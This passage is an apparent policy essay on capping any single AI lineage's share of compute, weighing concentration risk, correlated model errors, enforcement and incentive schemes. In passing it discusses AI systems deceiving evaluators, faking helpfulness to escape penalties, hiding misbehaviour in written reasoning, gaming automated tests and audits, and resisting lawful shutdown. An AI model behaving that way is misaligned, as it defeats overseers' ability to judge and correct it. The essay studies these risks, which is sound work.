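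The result isn't surprising, because the people deciding whether to limit Lido had a financial stake in its success. There were also better reasons to oppose the limit. A participant in Lido's forum discussion, *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?*, argued that a hard limit wouldn't address the underlying problem, which was that Ethereum's design favoured centralised companies that held their customers' funds. If Lido had turned depositors away, some might have gone to those companies.

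Lido's share appears to have fallen below 30 per cent by 2024 without any self-limit. That is mildly reassuring about Lido, but its depositors can switch services quite easily, unlike a hospital that has built its records system around one AI lineage.

### What carries over to AI lineages

The clearest lesson from India is to set a cap before anyone exceeds it. Once 45 per cent of payments go through one app, enforcing a 30 per cent limit means inconveniencing the public. No AI developer has close to 40 per cent of the world's compute, so a cap at that level wouldn't require anyone to give up compute today. That should make the cap easier to pass, although Lido's vote suggests that developers won't adopt one voluntarily if their investors have the final say.

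A limit on acquisitions alone would do little, since an AI lineage can grow by adding chips and customers without buying a rival. One practical advantage of the deposit cap is that the regulator only has to refuse a deal and never has to take anything away. A similar rule could usefully supplement a share cap, for example by stopping a developer near the limit from buying another's models.

A share cap would also need an exception like the one for failing banks. If a developer collapsed while hospitals depended on its models, its largest rival might be the only company with enough spare chips to keep the models running. The law could let the rival exceed the cap to do this, but set a deadline for getting back under it.

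Splitting is easier for AI lineages than it was for the Hunts, who needed relatives, brokers and bank accounts. Even if the regulator requires a new lineage's founder to be trained from scratch, a developer with a lot of excess compute is well placed to train one.

The biggest difference is in what makes two holders independent. The futures rules mostly try to keep information from passing between traders, because two people who don't know each other's plans will usually act differently. Two copies of one model may act alike even if they run on separate premises with no contact. Among the conditions for independence, only the requirement that systems be developed separately addresses this directly, so it should probably be the main condition for AI models.

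### A rule for counting lineages together

The following rule adapts these precedents. It is original, and its thresholds are only starting points. It assumes that models descended from one founder's weights already count as one lineage, whoever runs them. Separate lineages would count together under any of these conditions:

1. **Control.** One person or firm can direct the training, deployment or spending of both, or owns at least 10 per cent of both. A minority owner could rebut this by showing that the two develop their models separately and share no staff or plans.
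2. **Support.** Over the past year, one received more than a quarter of its compute or money from the other's owner, free or well below the market price.
3. **Agreement.** Their owners have an express or implied agreement to divide up customers, chips or decisions.
4. **Resemblance.** Their models make the same choices much more often than unrelated models do. This condition applies only where an institution combines their decisions, as when several models vote on a benefit claim.

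The first three conditions would apply along a chain, so if V's owner supports W and W's owner controls Y, all three lineages would count together. Resemblance wouldn't apply along a chain, because a long enough chain of similar models could join most of the industry. Two lineages that had counted together would count separately only after four quarters in which none of the first three conditions applied, so an owner couldn't separate them on paper the day before an inspection.

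It is important to limit the second condition to cheap or free compute. Developers rent chips from companies that have their own models, and a rule that ignored price would group the developers with those companies.

Here is an invented case to test the rule, with a 20 per cent cap on compute.

| Lineage | Share of compute | Connection with V |
|---|---|---|
| V | 20% | |
| W | 15% | Former V employees trained it from scratch. V's owner has a 9% stake and lends W 60% of its chips free. |
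| X | 12% | An unconnected firm trained it and pays for its own chips, but its models usually choose as V's do. |
| Several others | 53% | None |

No lineage exceeds the cap under its own name. A provenance test would show that V and W have unrelated weights, and the 9 per cent stake looks chosen to stay under the ownership threshold. But the free chips meet the second condition, so V and W count as one holder with 35 per cent and must give up 15 percentage points between them. If the regulator divided the joint allowance in proportion to their current shares, V would get 11.4 per cent and W 8.6, and neither would need to see the other's accounts.

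X keeps its 12 per cent because its owner can't direct V's chips and has a strong incentive to compete for V's customers. The rule would treat X differently if a ministry decided benefit claims by a majority vote of V, X and one other model. V and X are so alike that they would usually vote together and outvote the third, so the rule would count them as one adviser, and the ministry would have to find another model that doesn't resemble them.

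W's owners could regain their own allowance by paying the market price for chips for four quarters. If W then began taking customers from V, the two would have become separate in practice, and a cap that rewards such splits encourages competition. That is a much better outcome than five nominally separate companies sharing one budget.

But the people who built W learned their methods at V, so the two models might still both hold back when bidding for chips. No money or messages would pass between them, so the first three conditions wouldn't apply, and the fourth doesn't cover auctions. The regulator could test both models in simulated auctions, with no contact between them, to see whether they hold back more than unrelated models do. If they did, the regulator would still have to decide whether to group them. Extending the fourth condition to auctions would cover W, but it would also cover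 firms whose models had independently arrived at the same sensible price.

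## Costs of share caps, who would enforce them, and the alternatives

A share cap that everyone obeyed would still have drawbacks, because it restricts large lineages whether they are good or bad. Suppose the safest lineage would win 70 per cent of all tasks without a cap, and that it causes one serious accident per million tasks while its rivals cause five. The overall rate would be 2.2 accidents per million. A 40 per cent cap would move 30 per cent of all tasks to the rivals and raise the rate to 3.4.

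The regulator could exempt lineages it considered safe, but every large developer would lobby for an exemption and train its models to pass the regulator's test. A lineage with a hidden fault would also have an excellent record until the fault appeared. A better defense of the cap is that the extra accidents may be worth accepting if it prevents a rarer and much larger kind.

A cap also moves work to less capable models. If the leader gets 95 per cent of tasks right and its rivals 90 per cent, moving the same 30 per cent of tasks lowers the average from 93.5 to 92 per cent. The loss is smaller if customers move easy tasks, which any model can do, and larger if they have to move difficult medical diagnoses. Prices would partly determine which tasks move, because a leader that can't serve everyone will charge more, and customers with easy tasks will probably leave first. But the capped lineage's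 owner would collect the higher prices, so the cap could make that owner's compute more profitable than before.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives a reason to doubt that limits should apply to shares. He wants to protect "eudaemonic agents", which are conscious and enjoy things like art and friendship for their own sake. He cares about the total resources they hold, so other agents could be welcome even if they reduced the eudaemonic agents' share, as long as they increased the world's resources enough to compensate. By the same reasoning, a lineage with 90 per cent of compute might do no harm if it made everyone richer. But Bostrom also doubts that a group with an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth could stop stronger competitors from taking its property, which makes shares matter even to someone who cares only about totals.

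The third drawback is that a cap may prolong a competition that one benign leader would end. Shulman worries that competing emulations would have to adopt any alteration that raised productivity, even one that risked insanity or a change of values. He suggests that people should select and test early emulations carefully, so that benevolent ones could form a global authority before competition changed them. A 25 per cent cap would keep even a benevolent group in the competition.

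How much this matters depends on how likely the leader is to be benign. If a benign winner is worth 100, a bad one nothing, and continued competition 60, letting the leader win is worthwhile only if the leader is more than 60 per cent likely to be benign. This comparison leaves out the chance to change course. A regulator can lift a cap after ten good years, but may be unable to impose one on a lineage that is already in control.

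### Faults that every copy shares

The main benefit of a cap, apart from limiting anyone's power, is that it limits the damage from a fault in one model. Copies of a model share weights and often infrastructure, so a security hole or a bad update can affect all of them at once. In the example below, each lineage has a 2 per cent chance each month of a fault that disables all its copies for the month.

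| | At least one lineage fails | All AI work stops |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage does everything | 2% | 2% |
| Four equal lineages with independent faults | 7.8% | about 1 in 6 million |
| Four equal lineages, with half of each one's risk from faults common to all | 4.9% | 1% |

The average loss is 2 per cent of work in every row. Dividing the work among lineages makes failures more frequent but smaller, which is better if society can manage for a month without a quarter of its AI but not without all of it. This advantage shrinks quickly if the lineages share faults, as the last row shows.

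Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a public collection of tests called HELM, two related Llama models agreed on 97 per cent of such questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3, which had no publicly stated direct relationship, agreed on 99.87 per cent. A cap based on declared descent would count those two as separate lineages, but their separation would give almost no protection against shared mistakes.

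*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so dividing work among lineages may give less protection as models improve. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this correlation, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. On their own, these correlations are weak evidence that the models share faults. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even two people who picked probabilities at random, for events that happen half the time, would have errors with a correlation of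 0.75. Some of the models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives another reason for caution. If models lack the same piece of knowledge, their answers to the questions that require it should tend to be right or wrong together. Ali looked for such patterns across 24 models. After allowing for overall skill, he found that the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended mostly on one small model. After he removed the effect of letter preference on guesses, only a marginal pattern remained.

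Lineages probably share enough errors that a cap would protect less than the independent case in the table suggests, but these studies can't show how much less. They all measure wrong answers, while the faults that matter most for a cap may be security holes or hidden tendencies. A fault in particular weights might stay within one lineage even if every lineage gets the same trivia questions wrong.

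A lineage cap also doesn't protect against failures in shared hardware. Four lineages that rent from one cloud company can all stop when that company's network fails. If one of four equal lineages fails under a 30 per cent cap, the other three each hold a third of what remains, so they would all exceed the cap by continuing to run. The cap would need a temporary exception for outages as well as for bankrupt developers.

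### Why a local cap might not last

Bostrom argues that only a single top-level authority could control evolution. He imagines emulations competing for work. Those that hand over more of their thinking to efficient specialist modules outcompete the rest, until perhaps nobody conscious remains. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery. Bostrom says we have no good reason to trust that evolution will avoid these outcomes, though he doesn't claim that either will happen.

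If evolution is leading to a bad outcome, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. The first is to prevent harmful variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn and combine, and preventing that would mean stopping society from changing. Some people alive today would also copy themselves eagerly if they could, so the population would include such variants from the start. He therefore favours the second remedy, changing which traits help an agent spread.

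A ban on outsourcing thought would do this, but it would also give up much of the productivity that outsourcing brings. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth keeping, so that people outsource only where they gain most. He also suggests restricting what non-eudaemonic agents may own, enforcing property rights reliably, and prohibiting the creation of agents with values hostile to humans. The ownership restriction is the closest of these to a share cap, but it applies to one kind of agent rather than to any lineage that gets large enough.

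He doesn't expect markets to achieve this on their own, partly because the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good. A million people might all want it, but each would spend their money on something else because no single contribution would make a noticeable difference.

Bostrom argues that competition between governments makes such limits hard to enforce. If one country taxes its most productive agents and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour grows faster, so selection now operates between countries. The first country eventually becomes marginal or drops the tax, and it may drop the tax early if it foresees this outcome. Bostrom concludes that lasting control requires a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can maintain policies that reduce productivity.

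Shulman makes a similar argument about national rules for emulations. A country that allowed groups of self-sacrificing copies could outgrow countries that prohibited them. Those countries might then abandon their rules, and if they didn't, the faster-growing country might become strong enough to disarm them. It might also be more willing to fight. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who each faced a 90 per cent chance of death would be horrified, but copies that routinely accept deletion could regard the loss as a temporary shortage of hardware.

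The more a national share cap slows growth, the sooner this pressure would undermine the cap. If it lowered a country's annual growth from 10 to 8 per cent, an uncapped rival that started at the same size would take about 120 years to reach 90 per cent of their joint output. But Shulman has in mind economies that double in weeks. If output doubled every five weeks with the cap and every four without it, the rival would reach that share in about 63 weeks.

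The argument also fails if the cap doesn't make a country less productive. Bostrom makes an exception for policies that maximise a country's total productivity, and a cap might come close to that if it stopped a dominant developer from overcharging customers or buying promising rivals. A cap that forced hospitals to use worse models would be much harder to keep while other countries had no cap.

### Would the enforcer be too powerful?

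An authority that can restrain the largest lineage in the world is itself a concentration of power, which share caps are meant to prevent. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. Shulman describes how a ruler might fill the army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal emulation, and replace each copy before its loyalty changed. There might be enough copies to assign one to watch each resident. These copies could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny.

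But a singleton doesn't have to govern everything. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a self-enforcing moral code. A treaty with a single rule about shares of compute could be a modest version of the alliance.

A treaty may be unnecessary for now, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and the United States could apply share caps to most of it by domestic law. This would give one government control over the size of every leading lineage, and that government would be tempted to exempt the one its military used.

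A cap below one half can be easier to enforce because it meets the condition for Hendrycks's "AI Leviathan". If no lineage may hold more than 40 per cent of compute, the others together hold at least 60 per cent. Their owners and the governments behind them could then act together against a violator, for example by refusing to sell it chips, without any one of them being dominant. This coalition could still fail, because each member would prefer the others to bear the burden of enforcement, and a lineage with 40 per cent needs only a few partners to reach a majority.

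The enforcer's AI systems are another source of concentrated power. A regulator that used one lineage to monitor all the others would give it more authority than the cap allows any other lineage. Shulman's inspection teams would avoid this because every side contributes members. They would work inside an open-source program that all sides could check. Their messages would be short and public, to prevent secret codes, and any member could raise the alarm independently. After an inspection, the teams would return to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't use what they had learned to attack the territory they had inspected. The scheme requires copies whose loyalties each side has tested exhaustively, and developers can't promise that for current models.

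A share cap therefore needs an authority that can overrule the largest lineage on the size of its share, but that authority needn't control much compute itself. The law could let it order reductions by a published formula, subject to appeal in court, without letting it use the surplus or choose who gets it. It would still have wide discretion over which models count as one lineage. An authority that used this discretion to help its friends would be dangerous, though much less so than one that could also run the chips it took away.

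### Rewarding better behaviour

A different approach is to change which behaviour earns resources. This matters because, as Harris found, selection can favour deception along with ability. Suppose capability can add up to 1.0 to a program's fitness and deceiving evaluators can add up to 0.2. Under the conditions that make average fitness converge, it approaches the maximum of 1.2, which requires capability's contribution to approach 1.0 and deception's to approach 0.2.

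The proof assumes that the two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. If deception took effort away from useful work, selection would favour whichever mixture had the highest total, and that mixture might include no deception.

Harris's remedy is to allocate resources by automated tests, which would leave no human evaluator to deceive. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. A coding system might learn to recognise the test cases and return the expected answers without solving the general problem. Much valuable work, such as teaching or giving advice, is also hard to score without human judgment.

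Lo and Zhao instead examine how humans could reward AIs that help them. In their model, helping costs an instance a fraction c of its resources. Humans respond by giving some instances a reward B, measured as a fraction of what an instance normally earns. A helpful instance receives the reward with probability s, and an unhelpful one receives it by mistake with probability 1 − s. The difference between the two probabilities, r = 2s − 1, measures how well humans target their support. When s is above one half, selection favours full helpfulness if

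rB ≥ c

In other words, targeting (r) multiplied by the reward (B) must exceed the cost of helping. In an invented case, helping costs 10 per cent, the reward is 15 per cent, and humans correctly judge whether an instance is helpful 90 per cent of the time. Then r is 0.8 and rB is 0.12, which exceeds 0.10. A helpful instance ends up with an average of 1 − 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 1.035 units, and an unhelpful one with 1 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.015.

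Less accurate targeting weakens this incentive, but a small drop in accuracy may not, because helpful systems may also get more human assistance after a failure that hits a whole lineage. Suppose such a failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening in each training-and-deployment cycle, and the lineage can't recover without humans. By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection in the invented case still favours full helpfulness when humans are right 80 per cent of the time. The favoured level of helpfulness falls to about a third at 75 per cent accuracy and to zero at 70 per cent.

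Support after failures also matters less once AIs can repair themselves. With no other reward from humans, and the same cost and failure rate as above, even perfect targeting stops favouring helpfulness once a lineage's own ability to recover is about a fifth of what humans could provide. Someone also has to pay for evaluating AIs, while the benefits may go to everyone. When they are fully shared, people who don't evaluate do better in the model than those who do, and targeting eventually disappears. Public funding for evaluators would be the obvious response, though the model doesn't include it.

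### Penalties, and what happens when they end

Humans can also penalise AIs that don't help. In Lo and Zhao's example of a penalty on replication, honest compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a 90 per cent penalty, a helpful system keeps 81.9 per cent of its potential growth on average, because helping slows its growth and it is occasionally penalised by mistake. A system that gives up 15 per cent of its potential growth to fake helpfulness avoids penalties and keeps 85 per cent.

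Better evaluation widens this range a lot. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, reducing the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent would remove its upper limit, so honest compliance would beat faking even under the harshest penalty. An error rate of 20 per cent would narrow the range to between about 16 and 28 per cent. If faking were no more burdensome than helping, no penalty would make honest compliance the best strategy.

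Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

A share cap has an advantage here because measuring compute is easier than judging whether a model is honest. But owners could still disguise compute or split lineages, and those who comply could be punished because of false matches. A harsh penalty for exceeding the cap could therefore favour evasion in the same way.

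Good behaviour that depends on restrictions may also disappear after they end. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, fully helpful systems have a 5 per cent disadvantage in each training-and-deployment cycle, and there are 50 cycles in a human generation. If humans stop restricting unhelpful systems and don't favour helpful ones in any other way, the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful instances falls to about 8 per cent of its starting level within a generation.

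The decline can be much slower. In simulations where targeted help after failures continued, average helpfulness was still at least 87 per cent during the first human generation. It fell towards levels between 20 and 48 per cent, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to them. Anyone who checked soon after the restrictions ended could easily conclude that the good behaviour was permanent.

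Lifting a share cap would also let selection between lineages resume, but from a more even starting point. Suppose four lineages each hold 25 per cent of compute and grow by 10, 9, 8 and 7 per cent a quarter. Without the cap, the fastest would take about 17 years to reach half of the total. Its owner might cut spending on safety much sooner, because that spending would once again reduce its market share.

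### Where a share cap helps and where it is redundant

A share cap is most useful against faults that nobody has thought to test for, because it limits how much work depends on a model whatever is wrong with it. Rewards can favour only what evaluators notice. A cap also restricts the power of a lineage's owner. Even if a lineage were honest and helpful to every customer, one company could still decide who gets its services and at what price.

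A cap can also make targeted support after failures more effective. If one lineage ran most hospitals and power stations, people would have to restore it immediately, however it had behaved. If it ran a quarter of them, people could rely on its rivals for a while and insist on changes before restoring it.

A share cap is mostly redundant for a trait that evaluators can recognise accurately, such as refusing lawful shutdown orders. If rewards and penalties already make every lineage accept shutdown, a cap adds nothing, and it can't change the outcome if they make every lineage resist.

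A cap also does not protect against a danger that requires only one copy. Harris points out that even when nearly all programs have become as fit as possible, a small chance of one catastrophic program can outweigh all the benefits of the rest. A cap does not help if the problem is the total amount of AI, either. In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, humans can provide only a fixed amount of help after a failure, so each instance gets less as the number of instances grows, and the incentive to earn that help can vanish. Forty lineages with equal shares would dilute the help just as much as one lineage of the same total size.

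Share caps and rewards can also conflict. The natural reward for a helpful lineage is more compute, but a lineage at its cap can't use any more. Its owner would have less reason to keep it helpful just when it had the most influence. Priority after failures would still work, because a lineage that has lost most of its copies is well below the cap. Money would work too, unless a second cap limited wealth.

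The regulator could instead reward lineages that passed an independent audit with a larger allowance, for example 30 per cent of compute instead of 25. The cap would then restrict the safest lineage less. But passing the audit would let a lineage hold another 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, so developers would have a strong reason to produce models that were good at passing audits, whether or not they were safe.
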